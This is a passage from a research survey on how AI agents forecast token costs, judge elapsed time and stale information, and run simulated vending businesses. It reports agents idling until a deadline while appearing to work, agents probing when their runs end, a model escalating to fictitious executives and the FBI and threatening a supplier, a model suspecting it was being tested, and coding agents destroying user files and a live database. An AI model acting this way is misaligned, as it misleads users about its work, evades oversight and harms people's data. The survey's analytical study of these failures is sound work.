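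Input tokens were usually harder to forecast than output tokens. One reason is that the agent resends its history at every step, which magnifies any error in the forecast number of steps. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history, the agent sends 210,000 input tokens over 20 steps and 465,000 over 30, so taking 50% more steps than expected more than doubles the input. Lin and colleagues counted each piece of text only once, so this problem did not affect their models, but the forecasts were still too low.

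Some of the error would remain even if a model knew its own habits perfectly. Bai and colleagues ran each problem four times with each model. On average, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases the difference was thirtyfold. Human ratings of difficulty predicted token use only weakly. Of the problems that experts thought would take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

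Forecasting a task's cost with GPT-5.2 cost less than 6% as much as the task itself, but with Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 the forecast cost more than twice as much as the task.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that agents overestimated how long they would run, so agents do not underestimate every resource.

#### Are better agents better forecasters?

Lin and colleagues argue that forecasting cost is a separate ability from completing tasks, and cite a correlation of about 0.35. But they report this figure for three different pairs of measures. In the introduction, it is the correlation between task success and the interval hit rate. In one results section, it is the correlation between task success and judging whether a run is feasible, and in the next, it is between the hit rate and judging feasibility.

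The paper also says that the correlation with task success covers 20 combinations, but Warehouse has no success rate, so only 15 can be used. The correlation calculated from the main results table is about 0.45 for both the hit rate and the feasibility score. With 15 points, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.8. Individual comparisons support the argument better. On Search-R1, for instance, Opus answered more questions correctly than Sonnet (75.8% against 71.1%), but its intervals contained the true cost less often (23.1% against 36.5%).

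### What training improved

Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, to make forecasts for an easier version of Sokoban. They first fine-tuned it on correct answers, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for producing good answers itself.

Fine-tuning alone raised the model's accuracy at distinguishing feasible runs from impossible ones to about 90%, up from 25.5%. The test was split evenly between the two, so guessing would have scored 50%. The low initial score suggests that the model often failed to give a valid answer before fine-tuning, and the paper also attributes much of the gain to learning the right format. Reinforcement learning without fine-tuning failed because the model learned to answer "impossible" every time or to give invalid answers.

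Intervals improved less. The share containing the true value rose from 10.5% to 47% after both stages, and the midpoint was typically 28% away from that value. The abstract presents 47% as a ceiling, but it comes from one setting on Sokoban. Fine-tuning alone reached 54% in another setting. It reached 97% when the model learned to give intervals extending 1,000 tokens either side of the midpoint, but intervals that wide are of little use when the limit is 2,500 tokens. After both stages, the same small model reached 56.7% on Search-R1 and 78.5% on Warehouse, but 0% on SWE-bench.

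The Warehouse result may be partly due to how Lin and colleagues built the cases. For every feasible case, they set the cost limit at 1 to 1.2 times what the recorded run had spent. If the limit is $600,000, the run's total must be between $500,000 and $600,000. If the firm has already spent $300,000, it will spend another $200,000 to $300,000. A model that learned this rule could give a correct interval for every feasible case without understanding the business.

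Little of the training carried over to other tasks. Models trained on one environment and tested on another kept only 17–36% of their reward.

### Forecasting from records and trial runs

A separate model can make the forecast for the agent. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained a small statistical model on recorded runs to predict how many more tokens an agent would use. This predictor updates its forecast after each call to the language model and makes no extra calls.

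TokenCast divides a run into stretches and predicts how many calls each will contain and how much text it will add to the history. If one stretch adds $g$ tokens and the next contains $n$ calls, those calls will include $n \times g$ extra input tokens in total. For example, reading a 5,000-token file before 12 more calls adds 60,000 input tokens.

Ouyang and colleagues also asked the language models for intervals that should contain the true cost 90% of the time, which gives the clear target that BAGEN lacks:

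| Forecast | Intervals containing the true cost | Average width (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run, by the agent's model | 52.7% | 354,300 |
| Before the run, by TokenCast | 82.0% | 752,500 |
| During the run, by the agent's model | 77.0% | 232,000 |
| During the run, by TokenCast | 91.2% | 379,100 |

The models' own intervals were too narrow, especially before the run. TokenCast's were wider and came much closer to the target. Before a run started, the average error of its single best estimates was 2.2% larger than the strongest rival method's. Once calls had finished, its error was 27.8% smaller, so most of its advantage came from using information from the run.

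Ouyang and colleagues used these forecasts to set token budgets for recorded runs. The budgets allowed the same share of runs to finish with 21.3% fewer tokens than a fixed budget, but the researchers did not measure whether those runs solved their tasks. TokenCast also depends on records of similar work. On a new type of task, its error during a run was 47% larger than that of the model's own forecasts. After Ouyang and colleagues added 20 tasks of that type, its error was 15% smaller than the model's.

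Another approach is to run the task once and measure its cost. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran five coding tasks 2,700 times with the model Kimi K3, varying the task description and the amount of reasoning. Predicting a new task's cost from the other four gave a median error of 161%. One trial run, which cost 11 cents, cut this error to 36%, and ten cut it to 25%. Even with one trial run, a budget had to be 1.9 times the forecast to cover 90% of the settings.

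The 161% comes from a prediction based on only four tasks, so the trial run might have less of an advantage over a prediction based on more records. A trial run will also often finish the task, since the agent solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time. It is therefore most useful to someone who plans to run the same task many times or needs to choose between settings.

### Stopping a run that will fail

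A forecast could save money by showing early that a run is going to fail, but the models in BAGEN recognized this late. On runs that eventually failed, they still answered "feasible" more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Newer models are also too optimistic about success. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, had models read the log of their own run and forecast its score on hidden test cases. Every model's average forecast was too high, by 13 to 40 percentage points.

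Lin and colleagues calculated what would happen if the harness ended a run the first time the model answered "impossible". This would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model. The paper puts the cost at 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points of task success. Its breakdown by environment, with the counts added up across the five models, shows where the savings and false alarms came from:

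| Environment | Failed runs stopped | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 41 of 251 | 0–19.4% | 2 |
| Sokoban | 172 of 398 | 10.8–48.0% | 15 |
| SWE-bench | 44 of 125 | 7.0–50.7% | 0 |
| Warehouse | 293 of 320 | 41.9–90.9% | 545 |

Most of the stopped runs and nearly all the false alarms come from Warehouse, where the failures are artificial. The simulation has no natural pass mark, so Lin and colleagues took finished runs and assigned each a cash target and limits, chosen so that half the runs would fall short. The agent had never worked towards those targets. The other three environments are a better guide to real failures, and in them the savings were smaller and false alarms were rare.

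The paper's stated loss of success is hard to verify because the table it cites gives false alarms as a share of forecasts (2.2–6.6%), not of runs. A single false alarm ends a run, so a run with ten forecasts is more likely to be stopped by mistake than a run with one.

Those rates also appear too low. The paper defines them as shares of the forecasts made during successful runs, but for Warehouse it divides by about 1,280 forecasts per model. The 64 successful runs had 12 turns each, with no forecast on the last, so they could have included at most 704 forecasts. Dividing by 704 would put GPT-5.2's false-alarm rate on Warehouse at 25% or more, while the paper reports 13.8%.

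#### Counting the cost of the monitor

The BAGEN savings don't account for the tokens used to make the forecasts. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) counted both the resources used for monitoring and the runs that a monitor stopped by mistake when they would have succeeded. They also object to stopping runs based on budget forecasts such as BAGEN's, because a run that looks likely to exceed its limit might still succeed if allowed to continue.

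Suppose 100 runs cost $1 each and 70 succeed, so each solved task costs $1.43. A monitor is then added that costs 5 cents a run. Halfway through, it stops 15 of the 30 runs that would have failed and 2 that would have succeeded. The total falls to $96.50 for 68 solved tasks, or $1.42 each, so the monitor saves only about a cent per solved task.

Liang and colleagues trained small models to predict failure from the last few steps of a run. On SWE-bench Verified, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, their monitor lowered the cost per solved task by 4.5%. It kept 99% of the successful runs but caught only 5% of the failures. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the cost barely changed.

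Using a large model as the monitor raised the cost per solved task in every test on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 5 was the best at telling failing runs from successful ones, but its checks were expensive enough to raise the cost by 35%. On a set of costlier problems, the small monitor cut the cost per solved task by 24% for GPT-5.6 Luna, but it stopped more than a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded.

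#### Hard problems and bad attempts

An early warning that a run will fail may reflect only the difficulty of the problem. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 147,002 coding runs, many of them repeated attempts at the same problem. They compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem after 20,000 tokens, by which point agents had run a test in 87.5% of the runs in the main collection. A trained monitor gave the successful attempt the better score only about half the time, which is no better than chance.

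A monitor can do well on a mixed set of problems even if it can't tell which attempts at the same problem will succeed. When Srinivasan and colleagues gave a predictor each problem's success rate from other attempts, it ranked successful runs above failed ones 97% of the time across problems. Within a single problem it could do no better than chance, because every attempt got the same score. Liang and colleagues used one run per problem for each model, so their early signal may also come largely from problem difficulty.

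Forecasting how many more tokens a task will need matters when an agent plans to abandon a run and start again. Under a 75,000-token cap, an agent that stops after 20,000 tokens has 55,000 left for the new attempt, which has to repeat the exploration. Srinivasan and colleagues compared restarting with continuing in 224 combinations of model setup, token cap and stopping threshold. Continuing solved more problems at a lower average cost in 216 of them. With Qwen3-Coder under the 75,000-token cap, continuing solved 46.2% of problems, and restarting when the monitor signaled it solved 41.5%.

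These monitors were separate programs, so the agents' own forecasts might be better at the same point. BAGEN gives little reason to expect this, because its models recognised failure so late.

Restarting looks better when the new attempt can keep some of the old one's work. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) pairs a failure monitor with a restart that gives the new attempt the abandoned run's code edits. Srinivasan and colleagues report that this raised the share of problems one model solved from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting from scratch reached only 66.8%. The monitor was set to accept false alarms on a quarter of successful runs, so the benefit depended largely on keeping the work when an alarm was false.

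## Judging elapsed time

Time is harder for an agent to track than tokens, because much of it passes while the model waits for a tool and generates no tokens. A tool may return the same "build finished" message whether the build took one second or six hours. The order of the text shows that the build finished after the call, but not how long after.

*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) describes a model waiting for input as being in "temporal isolation". While writing, a model that knew its speed could in principle estimate elapsed time from the number of tokens it had produced. At 80 tokens a second, roughly the speed that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko measured for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 4,800 tokens take a minute. But this estimate covers only the time spent writing, and the speed depends on the servers running the model.

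The number of steps taken is another proxy for elapsed time. In a preliminary study of 200 runs in each of two harnesses, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that the number of events in a transcript had a correlation of 0.91 with running time in Anthropic's Claude Code but only 0.52 in OpenAI's Codex. The estimates agents made after finishing correlated slightly less well, at 0.86 and 0.48. Even the higher correlation only shows that runs with more events usually took longer, so an agent would still need to know how many minutes a typical step takes.

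An agent that misjudges elapsed time may be wrong about how long it has been running or whether something it looked up earlier is still true. Researchers have tested these two errors separately.

### How long the agent has been running

The AgentTime benchmark (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, October 2026) tests whether agents can work for a requested time, forecast how long a task will take and estimate afterwards how long it took. Its 222 tasks come from 18 existing benchmarks and include science questions, programming, computer use and research. The main experiments used Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, all at maximum reasoning effort.

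#### Working for a requested time

Each agent did every task three times in fresh sessions, and each time it was told to work for the full length of a different requested time. Each requested time was usually four times the next shortest, for example 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. The requested times ranged from 1 minute to 60 hours, though only four tasks had any above 8.3 hours. The agents could check a clock, but nothing stopped them when the requested time was up. A timer outside their working environment recorded how long they took.

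| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical miss | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.18× | 12.1× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.77× | 5.0× |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.86× | 1.9× |

A 2× miss means a run took either twice or half the requested time. Each agent ran each task only once per requested time, so results for single tasks are noisy, but the differences between agents are large.

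Fable mostly worked for as long as the task needed, regardless of how long it was asked to work. It overran the shortest requested time for each task in 79% of cases and stopped before the longest in 89%, typically after less than a third of the requested time. The requested time had more effect on open-ended work. On one optimisation problem, Fable worked for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150.

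Access to a clock did not prevent these errors. Asked to take 75 seconds on one chemistry question, Fable thought for ten minutes before it first checked the time. It counted the 75 seconds from that reading and still overran by several minutes, answering 15 minutes into the run. The clock was correct, but measuring elapsed time requires a reading at the start, which Fable hadn't taken.

The differences between agents come mostly from the models. When the researchers swapped the harnesses and compared 98 matching runs, Fable was on time in 5 runs in Claude Code and 1 in Codex, while Astra was on time in 60 runs in Codex and 26 in Claude Code. Part of Astra's drop may be because the swapped runs went through a different provider, where its median step took 25 seconds. Three steps of that length use up a 75-second request.

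An agent can also stop at the right moment without working until then, by running a command that waits. The researchers read the transcripts of 49 runs in which Astra finished an agentic task on time. In 11, it was still improving the result or running a necessary job near the end. In 24, it was re-checking earlier work, and in 14 it had apparently finished and then slept until the time was up. Waiting may often have made little difference to the score, since for each agent the longest requested time produced the same score as the shortest on nearly two-thirds of tasks. But a user who asked for an hour's work and got a result after an hour could not assume that the agent had worked the whole time.

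Agents may also look for signs of when someone else will stop them. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite an investigation by the Nightingale Collective into agents believed to come from OpenAI's internal runs. The Collective reports that the agents used an external "heartbeat", a signal repeated at intervals, to probe when their runs would end.

#### Forecasting and recalling running time

The agents forecast how many minutes each task would take them, then did the task in a separate session with no requested time. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three agents, but the median run took 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. Forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 for Fable, 2.9 for Astra and 3.8 for Sol. Although Astra could keep to a requested time, it was not good at predicting how long it would take without one.

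Sol's forecasts were about three times too high on both short and long tasks, so dividing them by three would remove most of the bias. A similar correction would not work for Fable and Astra, because their forecasts were only 1.3 and 1.4 times too high on average and most of their error was scatter in both directions.

A forecast can also be accurate by coincidence. In a preliminary study with older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both predicted that most tasks of rebuilding a program from scratch would take them around an hour and a half. Opus took 85 minutes on average, and 64% of its forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the true time. GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes on average, and only 1% of its forecasts were that close. Neither model's forecasts varied much with the length of the task, so Opus's were more accurate mainly because it happened to take about as long as both models predicted.

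That pace may come from descriptions of human work in the training data. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* found that models predicted minutes for tasks they finished in seconds. The models also relied on how complex a task sounded. On pairs of tasks where apparent complexity was misleading, GPT-5 ordered only 18% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Models do allow somewhat for being faster than people. In a preliminary AgentTime study, Fable 5 forecast about four times longer for a skilled professional than for itself, and Sol about three times longer.

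An assumption of this kind could explain why agents overestimate time even though the models in BAGEN underestimated tokens. Suppose an agent expects to write 20,000 tokens in 15 minutes, or about 22 a second. If it actually writes 40,000 tokens at 80 a second, it finishes in just over 8 minutes, ignoring the time its tools take. It has then forecast half the tokens it used but nearly twice the time. No study has yet compared the two forecasts on the same runs in this way, so this explanation is a guess.

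Agents' estimates of how long a finished run had taken depended on time cues in the transcript, such as a test report's "Finished in 2.34s" or log timestamps. On 23 tasks, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07 when it had the original session. Without the cues, its typical error rose to a factor of 5.38, and the errors for Fable and Astra rose to a factor of about 2.6.

Missing timestamps may not account for all of that increase, because those transcripts also lacked the models' reasoning. When a model answers a science question by thinking, removing its reasoning leaves little more than the question and the answer, so the model can't use the transcript's length to estimate the time taken. Most of the error for Sol and Astra came from the ten science questions. Without them, the estimates were off by 2.0× for Fable, 1.7× for Sol and 1.4× for Astra, which suggests that the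 steps remaining in the other transcripts were still a usable guide.

### How old the agent's information is

While an agent works or waits, the world around it changes. *Words to World* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) tested how agents handle this in a simulated home, where they had to do things such as run a device for a set period or cancel a scheduled action that had become unsafe. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code met every timing requirement on 10 of 15 tasks, and Astra and Sol in Codex each did so on 8. Fifteen tasks are too few to rank the agents, but a common problem was that agents scheduled an action correctly and still failed to get the device into the required state by the later checkpoint.

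*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, first published in October 2025 and later revised, examines when an agent should repeat a lookup. Its dataset, TicToc, contains 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios. Each conversation ends with a question that the agent could answer from an earlier tool result or by calling the tool again. The researchers wrote examples by hand, had GPT-4o generate the conversations from them, and filtered the results. They then made three versions of each conversation, which differed only in the time before the last question:

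| How fast the information changes | Example | Typical short gap | Typical medium gap | Typical long gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | Airline baggage rules | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Moderately | Hotel room availability | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| Quickly | Live auction prices | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

At least five people judged each version, choosing between a direct answer and a new tool call, with the option of only leaning one way. The researchers kept the 3,016 versions, out of 5,592, on which the judgements were clear. People wanted a new call in 1,112 of these and a direct answer in 1,904. (The paper gives the score ranges for the two groups the wrong way round. This looks like a slip in the text, since most models called tools more often in the group labelled as needing a call.)

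Dropping nearly half the versions leaves the easier decisions, so a model that fails on these would probably do no better on the dropped ones. The conversations involved no real hotel or auction, so the labels record what people expected an agent to do rather than whether the information had changed.

The study measures agreement with these judgements as

$$A = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{c}{C} + \frac{d}{D}\right),$$

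where $C$ is the number of cases in which people wanted a new call and $c$ the number of those in which the model made one. $D$ and $d$ are the matching numbers for direct answers. A model that always calls the tool gets every case in the first group right and every case in the second wrong, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing.

Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%. Low scores were unavoidable because the three versions of a conversation differ only in their timestamps, so without them a model can only go by the topic. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored more than 65%. Most models called tools more often with timestamps, including in cases where people wanted a direct answer. They seem to have treated the timestamps as a general reason to check again. The models the study names, such as o3, o4-mini and Qwen3, date from 2025 or earlier, so newer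 ones may do better.

When the researchers wrote out the gap between timestamps, for example "2 minutes passed", most models did not improve, and the rest gained at most 4 percentage points, so subtraction was not the main difficulty. The Qwen3 models seem to have mostly ignored the time, since fewer than 4% of their reasoning traces contained a timestamp.

The models apparently used the number of turns in the conversation instead. They called tools more often in longer conversations, with or without timestamps, even among conversations with similar time gaps. The number of turns is a poor proxy for the age of information, because a user can ask ten questions in two minutes or come back after a weekend and ask one.

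#### Why a timestamp is not enough

Suppose an agent looks up a company's share price and street address at 10:00, and the user asks about both again at 10:20. Both results are 20 minutes old, but the price has probably changed and the address almost certainly hasn't. The agent can calculate a result's age from timestamps, but to decide whether to look again, it must also judge how long that kind of information usually stays true.

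A model can learn from its training that share prices move within seconds, but it may have no information about how quickly a company's internal job queue changes unless the tool's description or output specifies how long a result stays valid. How often to check also depends on the resources each check uses and the harm that acting on an old value could cause. Conventional software has the same problem. In the AWS outage of October 2025, a process relied on a check that had become stale.

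Models may also have the relevant knowledge and not apply it. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, a general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little effect. A longer prompt with worked examples substantially improved o3 and o4-mini but barely helped most of the other models. In one example, a sensor has found a houseplant's soil wet. The agent doesn't need another reading after five minutes, because the soil cannot have dried out, but it should measure again after four days.

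Training worked better. The researchers fine-tuned five open models of at most 8 billion parameters on pairs of responses, one that people preferred and one they rejected, giving more weight to cases where people agreed more strongly. All five models' agreement with people rose sharply on 26 scenarios outside the 50 used for training, so they had not just memorised what to do for each topic. However, the time gaps in both sets came from the same ranges, so the models may partly have learned rules that fit this dataset, such as never repeating a lookup after three seconds.

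#### Supplying the time outside the prompt

A timestamp in the prompt is ordinary text, so a user's message can contradict it and the model can overlook it in a long transcript. In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) instead converted the number of elapsed seconds into 31 values and used these to adjust the model's internal activations, without adding any words to the prompt. The model then chose between actions, such as reusing or refreshing a saved result, where the right choice depended on the time.

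With the correct time, the model chose the right action in 93% of cases. This fell to 55% when the researchers set the time to zero and 33% when they substituted the time from another example. The model was therefore using the channel, but it also followed wrong times without detecting the error. A version trained on timestamps written in the prompt reached 99%.

The test is narrow. It used one model with 3 billion parameters and synthetic multiple-choice questions that a few lines of code can answer perfectly. The model was 51% accurate on questions about when a usage quota resets, which appeared in its training only in combination with other conditions. Unlike the models in TicToc, it never had to judge how fast information changes, because the prompts stated how long each item remained valid.

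## Stock and cash in a simulated business

An agent that misjudges what has changed over time can act as if something has happened when it hasn't. In a simulated vending-machine business, agents assumed that a delivery had arrived because its due date had come, and some never recovered from the mistake.

### How Vending-Bench works

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from Andon Labs, tested whether language models could run a vending machine over months of simulated time. Each agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It goes bankrupt if it cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row. Otherwise the run lasts 2,000 messages, which usually takes about 25 million tokens.

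To buy stock, the agent searches for wholesalers and emails an order to one of them. The goods reach a storage room a few days later, and the agent then gets an email confirming the delivery. It can't move anything itself, so it instructs a sub-agent, which stands in for a human worker, to put the goods in the machine.

The agent has one tool that lists the goods in storage and another that gives its money balance, and the sub-agent can list what is in the machine. Every morning the agent also receives the latest sales and any new emails. The agent can always look up its stock and cash, whereas agents in BAGEN's warehouse had to forecast their remaining costs. Most actions move the clock forward by five minutes to five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next morning.

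### A run that collapsed

The best-documented failure is the shortest of five runs by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which lasted about 18 simulated days.

The confirmation email for an order gives an expected arrival date. Backlund and Petersson found that agents usually assumed the goods had arrived as soon as that date came, though they could arrive later in the day. Sonnet's trouble began when it told the sub-agent to stock the machine too early, and the sub-agent reported errors because the goods were not in storage. Sonnet could have found this out by calling the storage tool first.

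Sonnet took the errors as a sign that the system had failed. Checking the storage room once could not have ruled that out, because the room would be empty whether the delivery was late, lost or never sent. Sonnet needed to check again later or wait for the second email.

In one run, the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku relied for months on a single check of its storage. The check was accurate at the time, but Haiku made it before the goods came and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. Although the goods did arrive, Haiku emailed the supplier every day, cutting its deadlines from 30 days to one second, and demanded $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50.

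Sonnet also misremembered the rules. It believed the business would fail after ten days without sales, so a late delivery looked like an emergency. Checking its balance could not have corrected this belief, because having money doesn't contradict a rule about sales. Sonnet would have had to reread its instructions. Under the real rule it was in no danger, because by its own later count it had $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days.

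Sonnet searched for an emergency contact and then emailed an "executive team" about a critical system failure. Backlund and Petersson's simulation has no support team to reply, and Sonnet cited the lack of a response as a reason to escalate further. It then sent an email announcing that the business was closing. The email did not close the business, but Sonnet treated it as closed from then on.

Checking the balance after a day could have shown Sonnet whether the closure had worked. Sonnet did see that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, which meant the business was still open, but it had already ruled that out. It concluded that someone was taking the money illegally and tried to report a cybercrime to the FBI.

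Checking the balance again would not have helped Sonnet at this stage. It had correctly put its losses at $24, exactly twelve daily fees, but misunderstood the cause. The storage tool would have been more useful, because the goods had probably arrived by then and finding stock to sell would have given Sonnet a reason to doubt that its business was over. The published excerpts do not show whether Sonnet checked its storage.

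When an agent stopped using its tools, the harness sent a standard reminder to continue its mission, which didn't mention stock, orders or money. Sonnet replied that "the business is dead" and that the matter now belonged to the police. Because the harness included the recent history with each request, Sonnet read its own recent announcements of the closure before writing another. Its last reply, at message 1,076, was empty.

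Other models also assumed that goods in transit had arrived, but reacted differently. In its worst run, OpenAI's o3-mini made this mistake and later began writing its tool calls as ordinary text, which had no effect, and continued for about 1,300 messages. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it had about half of its starting money. One call to the balance tool would have exposed the error.

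One agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did recover. It declared its business a failure at message 245 and then wrote hundreds of despairing messages. Around message 1,081, it reread an old email and saw from the date that the email had arrived after its failed attempt to stock the machine. It correctly inferred that the goods had been delivered, had the sub-agent stock them and made some sales.

### Differences between runs of the same model

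Sonnet also produced the best results in the study:

| Operator | Average final net worth | Lowest final net worth | Average units sold | Fewest units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 1,560 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 831 | 0 |
| Human (one run) | $844.05 | $844.05 | 344 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594.02 | $439.20 | 375 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373.36 | $264.00 | 23 | 0 |

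Net worth counts cash plus unsold stock at its wholesale price. Each model had five runs, so it had more chances of a bad run than the single human did. Even so, the same model with the same instructions could more than quadruple its money or sell nothing. Sonnet's lowest net worth matches the $476 in its crime report, so the collapsed run probably ended with nearly all its money intact.

In its best run, Sonnet tracked each product's remaining units and average daily sales, and worked out that it sold more at weekends. But it decided when to reorder by checking only the machine, not the storage room. It bought new goods while it still had unsold ones in storage, so its stock kept growing.

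#### Was a full memory to blame?

Backlund and Petersson also tested whether agents failed because their memory filled up. The harness gave each model only the last 30,000 tokens of history, well below what any of them could accept. Across nine models, the correlation between the average day sales stopped and the average day the history reached this limit was only 0.167. Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory was full, while Haiku stopped 24 days before its memory filled. Backlund and Petersson concluded that a growing input could not be the only cause of failure.

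That correlation depends heavily on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 but didn't fill its memory until day 111. For the other eight models, the correlation calculated from the same table is about 0.81. The 0.81 correlation doesn't show that full memories caused the failures, because a model that uses few tokens per simulated day will both fill its memory and stop selling later.

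In a better test, Backlund and Petersson ran GPT-4o mini with memory limits of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and the agents with more memory did worse. So losing old messages was probably not the main problem, though long inputs may have done some harm. Neither lost messages nor long inputs are needed to explain the delivery mistake. Sonnet's collapsed run lasted 18 days, and its memory took 51 days to fill on average, so the trouble probably started while the order was still in its history.

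### Results from newer models

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* page describes the benchmark's successor, which runs for a simulated year and scores agents only on their final bank balance. Deliveries can be late and suppliers can cheat or go out of business, so a promised delivery date is an even weaker sign that goods have arrived. The agents also have better tools for notes and reminders.

Some 2025 models still relied too much on such signals. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes Andon Labs on a run in which GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before it had received the order details, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, also from 2025, averaged just under $5,500.

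By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led that leaderboard with an average of $15,514.70 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,181.87. The scores aren't comparable with those from the first version, but they show that the best models have become more consistent. Astra had no collapse like Sonnet's. Its stated margin is $1,074, and a single run ending near the starting $500 would have more than doubled that, whether the margin is a standard deviation or a standard error. Weaker models can still lose nearly everything. xAI's Grok 4.3 averaged $35, although its successor, Grok 4.7, reached $10,537.

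A high score doesn't mean that an agent's beliefs about its business are accurate. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) notes that models "misremember prices all the time", so it counts a false price as a lie only if the true one was in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. The scores also can't show how often newer agents still mistake a due date for a delivery, because an agent that makes this mistake but looks again in the afternoon and finds its goods would lose very little.

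*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a larger business with 20 machines and one shared warehouse. Orders always take three days to arrive, and a daily report covers stock both in the warehouse and in transit, which leaves less room for the original mistake of confusing an order with a delivery. Four of the five models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, still earned less than a simple program following fixed inventory rules. The agents had trouble working out which actions were possible and managing the stock they had committed to. These problems are wider than the original mistake, and better information about stock does not seem to have been enough to solve them.

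An agent can also trust its surroundings too little. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on a post by Andon Labs, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the benchmark and remembered reading the paper about it. When a supplier closed, the model suspected a set-up, and it took customer complaints for test questions. It was partly right, because the designers did build in failing suppliers and demands for refunds. But an agent has to replace a closed supplier whether or not the closure is part of a test. Fable 5.2 came 12th. Its orders were too small to qualify for wholesale prices, though its suspicions may not have been the reason.

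### A robot that could not dock

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot in a real building and gave them tasks related to delivering butter. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of the trials, while people who operated the robot with the same tools completed 95%.

Some of the failures resemble the vending agents' mistake about deliveries. In one task, the robot had to bring butter to a user who had left the place marked on the map. The models were supposed to notice from the camera that nobody was there, but none did in any trial. In another, the robot had to wait until the user confirmed taking the butter. Grok 4 announced that it had delivered the butter and, six seconds later, headed for its charging dock. The models passed this task in 10% of trials and the human operators in 67%.

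During early development, the robot's charging dock malfunctioned while its battery was running low. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was controlling the robot, and the harness kept giving it the same instruction to redock. The model reported that the battery was at 19%, 14.11 volts and −0.91 amperes, that the robot was not charging, and that the docking command was timing out.

At first the model reasonably suggested that the sensors might not be detecting the dock, something might be in the way, or the dock might have no power, and it recommended that a person check. But the instruction came again and the attempts kept failing. By the 21st attempt the model was attributing every reading to memory corruption. Two attempts later it diagnosed the robot with "docking anxiety", and by the 25th it was writing a musical about the dock. Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce this in newer models. Claude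 Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis after each failure.

Nothing suggests that the model's first battery reading was wrong. It showed that the robot was low on power and not charging, but not why, since the battery would be at 19% and falling whether the robot couldn't find its dock or was sitting on a dead dock. The model kept producing new explanations without any new evidence that could distinguish between them.

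The later readings are less certain. A battery supplying 0.91 amperes should slowly drain, but the model still reported the same charge, voltage and current at the 25th attempt. Either the attempts came close together or the model was copying an old reading. Even a new reading would have helped little in finding the cause. In the finished version of the benchmark, the model could take a photograph to see whether the dock was in view, drive to a better position and try again, or send a message asking someone to check the dock's power.

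## File and database deletions after unchecked assumptions

The mistakes about deliveries in Vending-Bench lost a simulated business some sales, but coding agents have made similar mistakes with real data. In July 2025, one agent moved a user's files into a folder that did not exist. In April 2026, another deleted a company's live database, apparently assuming this would affect only a test environment.

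### Gemini CLI and the missing folder

Gemini CLI is a Google coding agent that runs commands on the user's computer. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager comparing it with Anthropic's Claude Code, asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents into a new one. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) retells Gupta's account of what followed. The agent said it couldn't rename a folder from inside it, and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as though it had worked.

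On Windows, the command `move notes.txt ..\archive` has two possible effects. If the parent folder contains a folder called "archive", the file goes inside it. If it doesn't, Windows treats "archive" as a new name for the file. Suppose an agent tries to create that folder, fails, and then moves three files:

| Step | Effect | Contents that still exist |
|---|---|---|
| Create the folder `archive` | Fails, so there is no folder | Notes, budget, photo |
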